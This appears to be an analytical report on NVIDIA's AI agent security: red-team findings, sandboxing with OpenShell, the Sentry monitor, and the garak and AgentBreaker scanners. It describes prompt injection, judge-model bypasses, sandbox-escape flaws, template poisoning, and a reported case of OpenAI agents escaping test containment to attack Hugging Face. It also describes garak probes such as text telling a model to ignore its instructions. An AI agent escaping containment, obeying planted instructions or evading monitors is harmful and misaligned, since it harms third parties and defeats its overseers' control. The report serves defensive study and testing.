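NVIDIA considers code execution the most damaging failure. Many developers give their agent a tool for Bash, the usual command language on Linux, because it replaces dozens of specialised tools. They then try to contain it with a list of approved commands or a second model that reviews each one. Both safeguards tend to allow routine jobs, such as running a project's tests or installing a package, that can run an attacker's code, as the team's package attack on Cursor had shown. Removing the command line may not be enough if the agent can still edit startup or settings files. NVIDIA advises developers to avoid command-line tools where possible and to block writes outside a folder whose files cannot run. If the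 agent needs a command line, developers should combine a short list of allowed commands with an isolated environment. They should also clean up filenames and document titles before these reach a command, since an outsider may have chosen them.

The third failure was a lack of egress control, which let the team connect directly to the machine an agent ran on. Where egress rules were narrow, the testers had to work entirely through conversation with the agent, keeping it cooperative, getting past filters on its output, and starting again when it began to refuse. This slowed them down and made their results less reliable. NVIDIA gives no timings, but this is the review's most direct evidence that a control made a difference. The review recommends a short list of approved addresses, as NVIDIA did in January, with rules that the agent cannot change.

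The last failure was storing secrets, such as passwords, access tokens and keys, in plain text where the agent could read them. Some were in places that most security staff would call careless, such as code repositories and the saved history of typed commands. Others were in environment variables, which are named values that the operating system holds in memory for a running program. If an agent can run commands, those commands normally inherit the same variables, and a single ordinary command will list them all. Conventional advice favours environment variables because the secret never sits in a file that somebody might copy or publish by accident. That advice is sound if a container runs only the company's own code, which reads the one value it needs.

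Egress control stopped the team from sending secrets out over the network, but the agents could still read them and repeat them in the chat, which was a permitted channel. NVIDIA therefore wants secrets kept in a secrets manager, a separate service that hands a credential to one process when that process needs it. Each credential should be short-lived, narrow in scope, and revoked when the task ends.

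### Why fixed rules come first

The most common protection the team encountered was a system prompt (the application's standing instructions) telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge the inputs or outputs. The testers regularly used prompts to get past both.

Prompt injection works because a model cannot reliably distinguish its instructions from an attacker's text, and a system prompt has the same weakness. A judge model has its own prompt, but it still reads material the attacker has influenced, and its verdict is also a language model's guess. A harmful request disguised as routine work may get past both models.

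In Anthropic's own test, its classifier for coding agents missed about one in ten dangerous commands. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts at that miss rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Real attempts are not independent, since the classifier may reject every version of a bad idea, or the attacker may learn from each refusal. A network rule that blocks an address, by contrast, blocks it on every attempt.

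NVIDIA ranks its recommended controls in rough order of importance:

1. Let only specific, authenticated users talk to the agent.
2. Run commands only in a hardened sandbox, and don't let the agent edit its own configuration.
3. Block outside connections by default.
4. Keep secrets out of files and out of the agent's environment.
5. Install packages only from validated repositories.
6. Give the agent only the tools that the job requires.
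7. Limit lasting storage, and never let the agent write to a folder from which something else later runs.
8. Use recent frontier models, particularly as judges.

In the last item, NVIDIA accepts that frontier models are harder to manipulate but maintains that a tester with enough time and skill can still subvert nearly all of them. The list's order suits the chat-connected agents that made up most of the sample. For an assistant that mainly reads outside email, egress control might deserve first place, because the attacker never needs to talk to the assistant.

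*Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack*, which NVIDIA's safety and security teams published in August, proposes a more useful role for judges. It separates behavioural controls, which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls, which limit what it can do. Warning signals, such as a score for unusual behaviour, may tighten the limits but never grant more access. Under this rule, an attacker who fools a judge gains only the access that the fixed limits already allowed.

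### Restricting the commands a model can write

A company can also apply fixed rules while the model is writing. The team tested this in May 2026, in NVIDIA's *Improving Bash Generation in Small Language Models with Grammar-Constrained Decoding*. Grammar-constrained decoding uses a grammar, which is a formal description of valid commands. Separate software removes every next token that would break the grammar, and the model chooses from the rest.

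In one example, a very small model had to delete the files named in a list. It had correctly written a command to read the list and the pipe symbol, which passes the result to another program. Its highest-scoring next token was a line break, at 17.30, which would have left the command unfinished. The start of `xargs`, the program it needed, scored 16.14. The grammar forbade a line break there and left 37 legal tokens, of which the start of `xargs` scored highest.

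The team generated grammars automatically from the commands' help texts, because writing them by hand is slow and error-prone. It then gave 13 small models the same 299 tasks, first with no grammar and then in a mode called constrained retry. In that mode, the model writes under the grammar, and a syntax checker inspects the command before it runs. If the checker finds an error, the model sees the error message and tries again with no grammar. The average pass rate rose from 62.5% to 75.2%, but not for every type of task:

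| Type of task | Number of tasks | Without grammar | Constrained retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing data | 57 | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| Filtering and transforming text | 65 | 55.1% | 72.5% |
| Gathering information and acting on it | 139 | 56.9% | 72.2% |
| Loops, chains and other complex commands | 38 | 69.4% | 69.0% |

The weakest model, Qwen3-0.6B, improved the most, from 16.7% to 59.2%, while a larger model from the same family gained one point. Constrained retry fixed 676 failures across all the runs. But of the 2,429 answers that had been right without it, 181 became wrong, mostly where a task had several good solutions or the grammar was incomplete.

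The gain may overstate how much a grammar would help a working agent. Constrained retry gives the model a second chance after a syntax error, and NVIDIA does not report how much of the improvement comes from that second chance. In the file-deletion example, the grammar covered only the commands that the correct answer started with. If the team chose grammars this way for every task, the models got a hint that a working agent would not have.

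The experiment measured reliability and did not include an attacker. A grammar could enforce some security rules, such as requiring encrypted web addresses or a time limit on every connection, and the filtering software would apply them regardless of the prompt. But these rules restrict a command's form, not its purpose. The grammar in the example helped the model delete files, and would have done so even if they were somebody's only backup. NVIDIA acknowledges that grammars made from help texts can be too permissive, since a program like `curl`, which fetches data from the Internet, has hundreds of valid options. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that even a harmless code grammar can weaken a model's refusals. NVIDIA treats the technique as one layer of defense and still recommends a sandbox.

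### OpenShell

The sandboxes that the July review suggests are Docker, a virtual machine and NVIDIA's own OpenShell. NVIDIA released OpenShell in March 2026. *Airlock* (2026), a research paper on containing rogue agents, describes its parts, and NVIDIA describes the policy checks. Together they give this sequence:

1. An operator gives the gateway, the central management program, a policy and the credentials that an agent may use.
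2. The gateway starts the agent in a sandbox and starts a separate supervisor for it. The operating system limits which files the agent and its programs can reach.
3. When the agent tries to contact an outside service, a small program in the sandbox intercepts the attempt and passes it to the supervisor. The sandbox has no other route to the network.
4. The supervisor compares the request with the policy. It can allow the agent to read from a service while blocking changes to the same service.
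5. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor adds the real credential and makes the connection itself.

Suppose the shop's assistant has permission to look up payments. The supervisor adds the shop's key to each lookup, so the assistant never has a key to reveal in the chat. If a planted instruction makes it request a refund, the supervisor blocks the request because the assistant only has permission for lookups. However, if paying refunds is part of the assistant's job, the policy has to allow them, and a manipulated assistant could pay one to a thief without seeing the key.

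OpenShell also includes a policy prover, which uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants anything outside a boundary the operator has set. NVIDIA tested the prover against other agents. According to Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, these agents spent twelve sessions, nine hours in all, trying to get permission to change a protected GitHub repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions on their requests and wrongly approved one that contained this permission. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the repository stayed unchanged.

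The result fits the July conclusion well, since the model made a mistake and the fixed check caught it. But NVIDIA was testing its own product, with one target and a boundary that was easy to state. A reviewer that refuses nearly everything is safe but useless, and the published account doesn't include how many reasonable requests this one refused.

Independent evidence is limited. *Steerability via constraints* (2026), which presents a competing sandbox, describes OpenShell's features as broader and better tested than those of its own sandbox. This assessment is based on a comparison of features, and the paper leaves a direct test to future work.

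### Flaws in the sandbox and beneath it

Deterministic controls can also have bugs. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65093* (2026), which reproduces a record that NVIDIA published on 25 August, describes a flaw that let an attacker escape from OpenShell's sandbox on Linux in versions up to 0.0.33. Its severity is 9.9 out of 10. *CVE-2026-65092* (2026), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, CERT.hr, describes a way to bypass the network policy, with a severity of 8.5. A third flaw, in NVD's *CVE-2026-65091 Detail*, let a malicious gateway run commands. A company can check its version and install an update to fix flaws like these, but it cannot fix a model's susceptibility to plausible stories the same way.

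The same day, the security company Oasis disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, an NVIDIA package that runs agents inside OpenShell. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), NemoClaw could run the agent's model on the developer's own computer through Ollama, a program with no login. To let the sandboxed agent reach Ollama, NemoClaw opened Ollama to every network the computer was on. If the developer visited a malicious website, the site could reach Ollama through the browser and alter the template that turns messages into the text the model reads. A hidden instruction would then accompany every message, even in new chats.

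The agent's sandbox gave no protection because the model server ran outside it. Elad Luz, head of research at Oasis, concluded that the damage an AI system can do depends more on what it is authorised to do than on how well it is isolated. Oasis sells identity security, so it benefits from this conclusion, but the refund example also supports it. A specialist quoted in the article says that NemoClaw's current design blocks the risky setup in the configurations it covers.

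NVIDIA has since tightened OpenShell's security too. According to the directory Agent Security Index's *NVIDIA OpenShell*, since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, gateways will not start unless the operator has configured a way to authenticate users. Earlier versions could presumably run without one, although the July review had listed authentication first.

### Sentry and the Hugging Face claim

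On 28 September, NVIDIA launched the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines OpenShell with a monitor called Sentry. Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic, so an agent that takes over the main processor cannot reach the monitor. In NVIDIA's newest server design, the BlueField-4 sits on the only path between the agent and its model, according to NVIDIA (2026). An agent cannot decide on a next step without its model, so closing that path should stop it even if it has escaped from its sandbox. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that few details are available yet on what quarantine involves. The speed helps only after Sentry has recognised a problem, and NVIDIA has not published how often Sentry detects problems or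 how often it stops an agent that was behaving properly.

The launch followed several reports of agents leaving their test environments. The best-known case was in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Justin Boitano, an NVIDIA vice-president, told reporters that the platform "could have stopped the breach" if the leading laboratories had already been testing their models on it. Reuters' *Nvidia releases safety software tools to stop AI agents from misbehaving* quotes him but reports the claim as "would have stopped", which is stronger.

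The claim is plausible, because agents that can contact only a short list of addresses find it much harder to attack another company. But the laboratories had also meant to contain their agents, and according to NVIDIA's August post, some agents exploited an unexpected path to the open Internet. It is not certain that OpenShell would have closed such a path, since its makers disclosed a severe escape flaw about six weeks after the breach. The obvious test would be to rebuild the attack and run it against the platform, which NVIDIA does not appear to have done.

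NVIDIA also gains if people believe the claim. It has bought the victim, Hugging Face, for about $13 billion and is promoting the remedy. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects broad safety regulation and presents rogue agents as an engineering problem, and a product that solves the problem would support his case. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the platform as apparently embodying that philosophy. According to the article, the debate about rogue agents hardly touches on people who use AI to attack others. An attacker who runs an agent on his own machines has no reason to install OpenShell.

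In *OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, Ashley (2026) asked in March whether OpenShell was an open standard or a product launch. So far, "open standard" is a fair description of OpenShell itself. Anyone may read, change and reuse the code, and NVIDIA says it can be extended to Arm and Intel processors. Sentry is closer to a product because it needs NVIDIA hardware, although *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Infosecurity Magazine) describes it as an optional layer.

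ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Unveils Security Platform To Stop AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were using the platform at launch, but Biometric Update says only that they were working with its technologies. Biometric Update's examples range from SpaceXAI, which says it uses the platform, to Scale AI, which was still working towards an integration. Anthropic is a partner, but OpenAI, whose agents attacked Hugging Face, is not on the list.

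### Who writes the policy

Earlence Fernandes, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told ETV Bharat that the platform was a step in the right direction. He objected that traditional security does not yet have a way to define a good policy. An agent needs access to real resources to be useful, and working out the minimum it needs is difficult.

NVIDIA's launch post compares OpenShell to the web browser, which made the Internet safer by putting each page in its own sandbox. The comparison helps explain Fernandes's objection. Browser makers could write one strict rule for nearly all pages because a page can be useful without seeing the user's other pages. An agent is useful because it moves between the email, the customer database and the payment provider, so each company has to decide how much access to give it. Fernandes's point also applies to the policy prover,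 which can show that a policy stays inside a boundary but needs a person to set that boundary.

NVIDIA admits that a policy can be wrong even when the software enforces it perfectly. Its August post offers four profiles as a starting point:

| Profile | Typical work | Required controls |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Coding with disposable data | No credentials for live systems, restricted network, recorded sessions |
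| Connected | Development work with approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, limits on spending and request rates, full logs |
| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access for one task, independent checks, human approval of high-impact actions |
| Adversarial | Red-team runs and models without safeguards | Communications blocked by default, automatic quarantine, strongest isolation |

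The profiles narrow the choice, but "access for one task" still requires somebody to know in advance what the task needs. That is hard, because people often use an agent when nobody knows. The Hugging Face attack came from the kind of work in the last row, where the rule is simplest because a test agent usually has no reason to reach anything outside the test. The table is much less helpful to a company that wants its agent to handle customer complaints.

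Trend Micro, which sells security software, argues that OpenShell has a different gap. It controls what an agent can do on its machine but does not inspect what agents tell each other, so one compromised agent could mislead the next. According to NVIDIA's current description, the supervisor can now partly address this by applying rules to messages in the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for agents to connect to tools. For example, it can allow reads while blocking changes. But these rules control access, so they cannot detect a false report that one agent sends another in a permitted message.

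A company can also start with a strict policy and loosen it as the agent runs into limits. OpenShell lets agents request more access, and Salesforce has connected these requests to its chat service Slack, where employees approve or reject them. Most companies will probably arrive at a working policy this way. But it brings back approval prompts, and the team warned in its January guidance that people who see many requests stop reading them. The policy prover can catch an approval that crosses a stated boundary, as it did in NVIDIA's test, but approvals within the boundary still depend on the employee's judgment.

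## garak, the scanner for language models

garak is an open-source program that sends a language model a large number of attack prompts and automatically judges the replies. The name stands for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. Whereas OpenShell limits what an agent can do, garak looks for ways to make a model misbehave, which is red teaming in the narrow sense. Its developers compare it to Nmap, a program that security staff have used since the 1990s to find out which machines and services are running on a network. Nmap sends data to the network and analyses the responses, and garak does much the same with prompts and replies.

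### From a personal project to an NVIDIA tool

Leon Derczynski started garak in 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, dates the code repository to 10 May 2023 and lists Derczynski's personal account as its previous home. The piwheels release list for garak shows several new versions by that July. The copyright notice on the project's page still names Derczynski.

Derczynski was working at NVIDIA by June 2024, when the research paper *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) described the tool. His co-authors were Erick Galinkin and Jeffrey Martin, also at NVIDIA, Nanna Inie at the IT University of Copenhagen, and Subho Majumdar at a company called vijil. The paper linked to a repository under Derczynski's own account, but by May 2025 it was under NVIDIA's, so the repository moved between those dates. NVIDIA and outside volunteers now maintain garak, and its licence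 lets anyone use and change it.

According to his NVIDIA biography, Derczynski leads garak with the team behind NeMo Guardrails, the company's software for filtering what goes into and comes out of a model. Some outsiders, including Cankurt in *Garak*, a May 2026 review of the tool, assume that it belongs to the AI Red Team. It is connected to the red team through Derczynski and Galinkin, who both signed the team's advice post of October 2025. NVIDIA's *Erick Galinkin* also lists Galinkin as an author of the post against CVEs for models. The red team therefore probably uses garak, but its published case studies don't appear to credit any finding to a garak scan.

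There is better evidence that NVIDIA uses garak on its own models. The company's risk procedure makes garak a highest-priority assessment before release, and NVIDIA distributes it in a ready-made container for evaluating models.

### How a scan works

Suppose the shop wants to scan its chat assistant. A scan uses these parts:

1. The *generator* is the connection to the system under test. The name is confusing, because it refers to the target that generates replies and not to anything that generates attacks. It can be a model from Hugging Face or OpenAI, or any web service that accepts and returns text, so the shop can test its finished assistant with the standing instructions in place.
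2. A *probe* sends prompts that aim at one kind of failure. It sends each prompt several times because a model's answers vary. According to garak's project page, the default is ten.
3. A *buff* changes the prompts before they reach the target, for example by paraphrasing them, putting them in lower case or encoding them. Buffs are optional.
4. A *detector* reads each reply and decides whether it shows the failure. A reply that does is a hit, and one that does not is a pass.
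5. The *harness* runs the whole process and decides which detectors judge which probes. By default, each probe specifies its own detectors. According to garak's *Managing it*, another harness runs every chosen probe with every chosen detector.
6. The *report* records every prompt, reply and verdict in one file and copies the hits into a separate log. It also summarises the results on a web page, which can sort them by a published list of risks such as OWASP's.

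The probes cover a wide range of failures, and only some of them are about security in the usual sense:

| Probe family | What the target does if the probe succeeds |
|---|---|
| promptinject | Follows text that tells it to ignore its instructions |
| encoding | Decodes a disguised message and repeats it |
| leakreplay | Completes passages from books or newspapers that it may have memorised |
| xss | Writes an image address that could carry the conversation to another server |
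| av_spam_scanning | Writes a harmless test string that antivirus software treats as malicious |
| snowball | Gives a wrong answer to a question that is too hard for it |
| packagehallucination | Writes code that uses software packages that do not exist |

Some detectors search for particular words. If a jailbreak tells the model to play a character without rules, for example, the detector looks for the character's name at the start of an answer or a phrase announcing that the jailbreak worked. Other detectors are small trained models that classify a reply as, say, toxic.

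Derczynski and colleagues publish samples from a scan of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which logged 11,426 hits. In one, the model said that 7253 was not prime because it was divisible by 19 and 383. This is wrong, since 7253 is prime and 19 × 383 is 7277, but it's hard to call the error a security flaw. In another, the prompt broke off partway through an ethnic slur that a politician had used about a rival. The model completed the word, then added that many people considered it racist. The scan recorded this as a failure, although a newspaper might print the same sentence. A person therefore has to read the hits before deciding what they mean.

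### One probe from prompt to score

When programmers ask a model for code, the code often imports packages that other people have written, and sometimes the model makes up a package name. USENIX, an association of computing researchers, describes how an attacker can exploit this. The attacker asks a model for code, notices an invented name, and publishes a malicious package under it. Another user who later asks a similar question may get code with the same invented name and install the malware. The attack resembles the one using misspelled packages that the red team worried about in its Kaggle study, except that here the wrong name comes from the model.

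garak's probe asks the target for code in a particular programming language. The matching detector picks out the packages that the code imports and looks up each one in a list of packages that exist. If a name is missing, the reply is a hit. The probe has separate versions for different languages, so that it can check Python code against PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and JavaScript code against a similar store called npm.

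The result depends on the date of the package list. Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the detector checks PyPI as it runs, but according to garak's current documentation it uses a stored list, by default one from 9 December 2021. It would then presumably count any library released later, such as LangChain (2022), as invented. A newer list may include invented names that attackers have already registered, in which case the detector will let the dangerous reply pass. Testers should therefore check hits by hand, and the best list probably dates from shortly before the model's training ended.

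Suppose one prompt produces ten replies and two of them import a package that is not on the list. The attack success rate is 20%. garak's *Reporting* explains why this rate can understate the danger: an attacker needs only one success and can keep trying. garak therefore also calculates hit@k, the chance that at least one of *k* replies is a hit. With *n* replies, of which *c* are hits, the standard estimate is:

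hit@k = 1 − (ways to choose k replies from the n − c passes) ÷ (ways to choose k replies from all n)

If two of ten replies are hits, hit@1 is 20%, hit@5 is about 78% (1 − 56/252), and hit@10 is 100%. garak averages these figures over all the prompts. Hit@k is also a reasonable measure for invented packages, because the repeated attempts would come from many ordinary users asking similar questions.

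Neither number shows whether the model repeats the same invented name. An attacker has to publish a package under a name that the model will give to a later user, so ten replies that invent the same name are more dangerous than ten that each invent a different one. The report keeps the full replies, so a tester can check them for repeated names. *Importing Phantoms* (2025), by members of the garak project, studies this failure across models and identifies patterns that help developers estimate how risky a model is before they choose it.

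### An attacker that responds to the target

Most probes send prewritten prompts. Derczynski and colleagues point out that such prompts become less useful over time, for the same reasons that public benchmark prompts do. garak therefore includes a probe called atkgen, in which a second language model talks with the target and tries to draw out toxic replies.

The developers trained the attacking model as follows:

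1. They took a public collection from Anthropic of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model.
2. They ran an automatic toxicity detector over the model's replies and kept the conversations in which it found something toxic.
3. From these conversations, they extracted pairs made up of something the model had said and what the person said next.
4. They trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to produce the person's line when it is given the model's line.

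The result is a program that responds to whatever the target has just said in the way that successful provokers did. Each conversation lasts up to five exchanges. In the paper's tests, the detector judged this share of each target's replies to be toxic:

| Target | Toxic replies |
|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 26.7% |
| GPT-2 | 17.0% |
| GPT-3 | 10.5% |
| Wizard uncensored | 5.7% |
| Vicuna | 3.8% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9% |
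| GPT-3.5 | 1.0% |

The probe got toxic text out of all seven models, which is notable for such a weak attacker. But the differences between the models at the bottom of the table are unreliable. The paper gives the sample as ten conversations per model in one place and twenty in another, and either number is too small to separate 1.0% from 2.9%. The developers also used the same off-the-shelf detector, which they describe as of unknown quality, to choose the training data and to score the results. If it wrongly flags some harmless phrase, the attacker may have learned to elicit that phrase.

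Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The attacker sees only the target's latest reply, so it cannot build up an attack over several turns. Developers have also widely used Anthropic's conversations to teach models what not to say, so newer targets may already have seen the same provocations. To address this, garak can save its successful attacks, which a user can add to the training data. In June 2026, the project's page still called atkgen a prototype that uses GPT-2 and can test only for toxicity. garak also has other automatic attackers, including two that refine a jailbreak over many attempts.

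### From hits to grades

A pass rate of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how other models do on the same probe. garak therefore compares the target with a group of recent models that its developers have already scanned, which garak's *Calibration* calls the "bag". The developers choose small, medium and large models, take no more than two from any provider, and prefer models with public weights because they are the easiest to scan.

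For each combination of probe and detector, garak calculates a Z-score:

Z = (target's pass rate − average pass rate in the bag) ÷ standard deviation in the bag

The standard deviation measures how widely the bag's results are spread. Suppose the target passes 80% of the time on the package probe, while the bag averages 90% with a standard deviation of 8 points. The target's Z-score is −1.25, which would put it in roughly the worst tenth of models. If every model in the bag had the same result, the standard deviation would be zero and the Z-score couldn't be calculated, so garak sets a minimum standard deviation.

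garak then converts both the pass rate and the Z-score into grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). On the relative scale, the bottom 15% counts as terrible, the top 15% as great and the middle 10% as average. The developers set the boundaries of the absolute scale from experience. The combined grade for the probe is the lower of the two, which matters because a good Z-score can conceal a bad result. If most models fail a probe nine times in ten, a model that fails eight times in ten looks excellent by comparison, and an attacker would still have an easy time with it.

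Relative grades also depend on which models are in the bag. Companies that rent out models usually keep the weights private and run their own filters in front of them, so a bag that favors public weights probably leaves out many of the best-protected commercial models. A model with a good relative grade may therefore be only average among the products a customer is considering.

garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* describes how to combine the grades into a single score for people who want one. The developers sort probes into tiers by importance, and the package probe is in Tier 1. garak takes the harmonic mean of the grades in each of Tiers 1 and 2, then averages the two means, counting Tier 1 twice. A harmonic mean gives low values more weight than an ordinary average does. For example, if four Tier 1 grades are 5, 5, 5 and 1, the ordinary average is 4 but the harmonic mean is 2.5. If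 the Tier 2 mean is 4, the final score is (2 × 2.5 + 4) ÷ 3, or 3.0 out of 5.

The same page warns users never to rely on this score in place of the full report, which it says is always a security risk. It also says scores are comparable only between runs with the same version of garak and the same settings. A newer version will probably give an unchanged model a worse score, as the developers intend.

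### The safety recipe: from 56% to 63%

NVIDIA's *Safeguard Agentic AI Systems with the NVIDIA Safety Recipe* reports the best-known garak result on a model the company had worked on. The recipe further trains an open model on safety data, much of it replies written by the same model or a closely related one. Using garak, NVIDIA measured a "product security" score of 56% before the training and 63% after it, with no measurable loss of accuracy on other tasks. A separate score for harmful content rose from 88% to 94%.

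NVIDIA defines the 63% as the percentage of probes on which the model performs above average, not the share of attacks it resisted. A typical model would be above average on about half of the probes, so the model was already slightly better than typical before the training, which raised its score by about 7 percentage points.

This measure ignores the size of each change. A model that went from just below average to just above it on seven probes would gain as much as one that went from very poor to nearly perfect on the same seven. A large improvement on a probe where the model was already above average would add nothing. The model could also get credit on a hard probe that it still failed most of the time, as long as other models failed more often. NVIDIA does not give the pass rates before and after, which a reader would need to learn how much safer the model became.

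NVIDIA describes the model only as open-weights, so it is unclear whether it was NVIDIA's own. The company also doesn't say whether the training data contained prompts similar to garak's. The probes are public, and if some resembled the training examples, the gain on new attacks would probably be smaller than 7 points.

### Fujitsu's comparison of four scanners

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024), by researchers at Fujitsu, compares garak with three other open-source scanners: Microsoft's PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and Giskard's scanner. The researchers ran each one against Llama 3 8B, Command R, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. They used garak 0.9.0.14, from the summer of 2024, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

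garak had the widest range of attacks and supplied most of the prompts. It had 3,947, against 1,008 for CyberSecEval, 330 for PyRIT and 190 for Giskard. Its attacks also had the highest reported success rates in most cases. But each scanner's own detectors produced these rates, and the researchers wanted to know how far to trust them. They therefore labelled 1,045 replies by hand as successful or failed attacks, 350 of them from garak, and compared the labels with the scanners' verdicts. The ranges below cover garak's results on the four models:

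| garak's attacks | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 802 | 39–73% | 10.7–17.2% |
| Automatically optimised attack strings | 41 | 36–51% | 0.05–0.2% |
| Context and continuation | 2,852 | 11–25% | 13.2–26.4% |
| Harmful code | 252 | 45.8–82.4% | 14.5–18.3% |

Fujitsu found detector errors in all four scanners. PyRIT, which uses a language model as its judge, was the most reliable overall, although one of its margins of error was 22.7%. garak's errors came largely from matching exact strings. In one case, its detector searched the reply for a character's name followed by a colon. The model played the character but wrote the name without the colon, so garak recorded a pass.

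The largest margin, 26.4%, was for context and continuation attacks on Command R, where garak reported a success rate of 23%. The researchers draw these margins as error bars around the success rates, which would put the real rate for these attacks anywhere from zero to about 49%.

Brokman and colleagues say that this maximum margin corresponds to "a 37% error rate in detecting successful attacks". They do not give the calculation. The wording suggests that garak missed 37% of the attacks that had worked. Elsewhere, though, they write that the misclassification of an attack can reach 37%, which could include failed attacks that a scanner wrongly counted as successes. The two readings have opposite effects on a reported rate. Suppose garak collects 1,000 replies and 300 of them are really successful attacks:

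| What the 37% means | Successes found | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors, for comparison | 300 | 0 | 30.0% |
| garak misses 37% of successes and raises no false alarms | 189 | 0 | 18.9% |
| garak is wrong about 37% of successes and 37% of failures | 189 | 259 | 44.8% |

The same error rate could therefore make a model look much safer or much less safe than it is. Comparisons between models also become less reliable, because a string detector may miss more answers from a model that phrases them unusually.

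The 37% is a worst case, for one type of attack on one model, and it is based on few replies. The researchers labelled 90 garak replies for context and continuation attacks. If they divided these evenly among the four models, each margin depends on about 22 replies, and one different verdict could shift it by more than four points. The labelled replies also came from two probe families, goodside and misleading, but the paper lists only the continuation probe among garak's attacks in this category. The 26.4% may therefore describe different detectors from the ones that produced the 23%.

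The tiny margins for optimised attack strings are almost certainly a mistake. One wrong verdict among the 60 replies labelled for that category would be 1.7%, so a margin of 0.05% is impossible if it measures wrong verdicts. The figures are probably fractions printed as percentages, which would make the real range 5% to 20%.

The researchers also left out ambiguous replies. This made the labels more reliable but probably made the detectors look better than they are, since these replies are the hardest to judge. Their main conclusion, that a scanner's verdicts need checking, still seems sound. They recommended minimum accuracy standards for detectors, and suggested garak for large organisations that want a broad set of ready-made tests and PyRIT for teams that want to write their own.

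### What garak has changed since

The developers now test their detectors in much the same way as Fujitsu did. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes comparing the detectors' results with replies labelled by people or by language models. The comparison measures precision, the share of reported hits that are real, and recall, the share of real hits that the detector finds. Detectors are ranked by F1, the harmonic mean of the two. The sample results file in the documentation is dated January 2026 and covers 38 detectors, but some detectors have not been tested.

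The ranking is fairly lenient. In the example of 1,000 replies, a detector that misses 37% of successful attacks and raises no false alarms has a precision of 100%, a recall of 63% and an F1 of 0.77, which garak labels "good". If it also wrongly flags 37% of the failed attacks, its F1 drops to about 0.51, which is still "moderate". Recall is more useful than the label to a user who cares about missed attacks.

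garak also reports a confidence interval, the range in which the real success rate probably lies, when it has at least 30 results. If it has accuracy figures for the detector, the interval takes the detector's mistakes into account. This can make a big difference, because anyone who knows how often a detector errs in each direction can work back from the reported 18.9% or 44.8% to the real 30%. If garak has no such figures, it assumes that the detector is perfect, and the interval may be narrow and wrong.

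Fujitsu had listed two further gaps, support for other languages and attacks that users can adapt to their own application. garak's current documentation has sections on translation and context-aware scanning, which seem to address both. In a context-aware scan, garak records the attacker's technique separately from the intent, which is what the attacker wants. The report includes a grid of techniques and intents, with the target's pass rate in each cell. Derczynski and colleagues had suggested a similar grid in 2024 as a way to think about garak's results. For the shop, the grid might show that role-play gets the assistant to insult customers but not to promise refunds.

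In June 2026, the project's page listed version 0.15.0 and 21 families of probes. That list is incomplete, since Cankurt counted more than 50 probe modules in May. He also reports that version 0.15.0 added a probe that attacks over several turns of conversation and another, Agent-breaker, that tests the tools available to an agent. The similarly named AgentBreaker is a separate scanner, whose makers say that model scanners overlook an agent's tools. garak's developers have evidently seen the same problem, but no published results show how well the new probe addresses it.

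### Why the developers reject benchmark scores

Derczynski and colleagues wrote in 2024 that it would be "pointless" to treat garak's results as a benchmark. One reason is that users choose their own probes and settings, so results from two organisations are rarely comparable. The other is that a failure depends on what the model is for. A model that writes insults is a problem in a shop's customer chat, but it may be doing its job for a novelist who needs an unpleasant character. The researchers even argue that a model without a policy has no failures, because it has nothing to violate.

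A benchmark can test only for failures that somebody already had in mind. "garak: A Framework for Security Probing Large Language Models" therefore presents garak as a tool for discovery, meant to show a company weaknesses it had not thought of, which the company can then investigate and write into its rules. On this view, a scan that finds one surprising and serious hit is more useful than one that produces an impressive percentage.

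NVIDIA's safety recipe uses garak in a way the paper advises against. The company reports the 56% and 63% under a heading about "leading" security benchmarks, and thanks Derczynski and Galinkin among the contributors. The comparison is defensible if NVIDIA used the same version and settings both times, since garak's documentation allows comparing such runs. It shows that the training helped on some probes, but it does not support ranking the model against another company's or telling a customer that the model is 63% secure.

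The argument for discovery also has a weakness, because most of garak's probes repeat published attacks. A company will discover problems that are new to it but seldom new to attackers, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody can list all the ways a model might fail. The paper also places code execution and access controls outside garak's scope, so a scan would miss two of the three flaws that the red team finds most often in language-model applications. If the shop's assistant could open every customer's order history, garak might give the model excellent grades without detecting the problem.

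## AgentBreaker, a scanner for agents

AgentBreaker is a scanner that prompts an agent to list its tools, then tries to misuse each one through conversation. It looks for flaws such as an assistant being able to open every customer's order history. Bar Lanyado and Eliya Cohen of NVIDIA presented it at Black Hat USA on 6 August 2026. They also described how to train a small open model to carry out the attacks nearly as well as the best commercial models they tested, at about a hundredth of the price.

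### Who built it, and what is public

Lanyado and Cohen probably did not belong to the AI Red Team, at least until recently. The slides that Lynch and Harang showed at the same conference a year earlier list ten members, but not Lanyado or Cohen.

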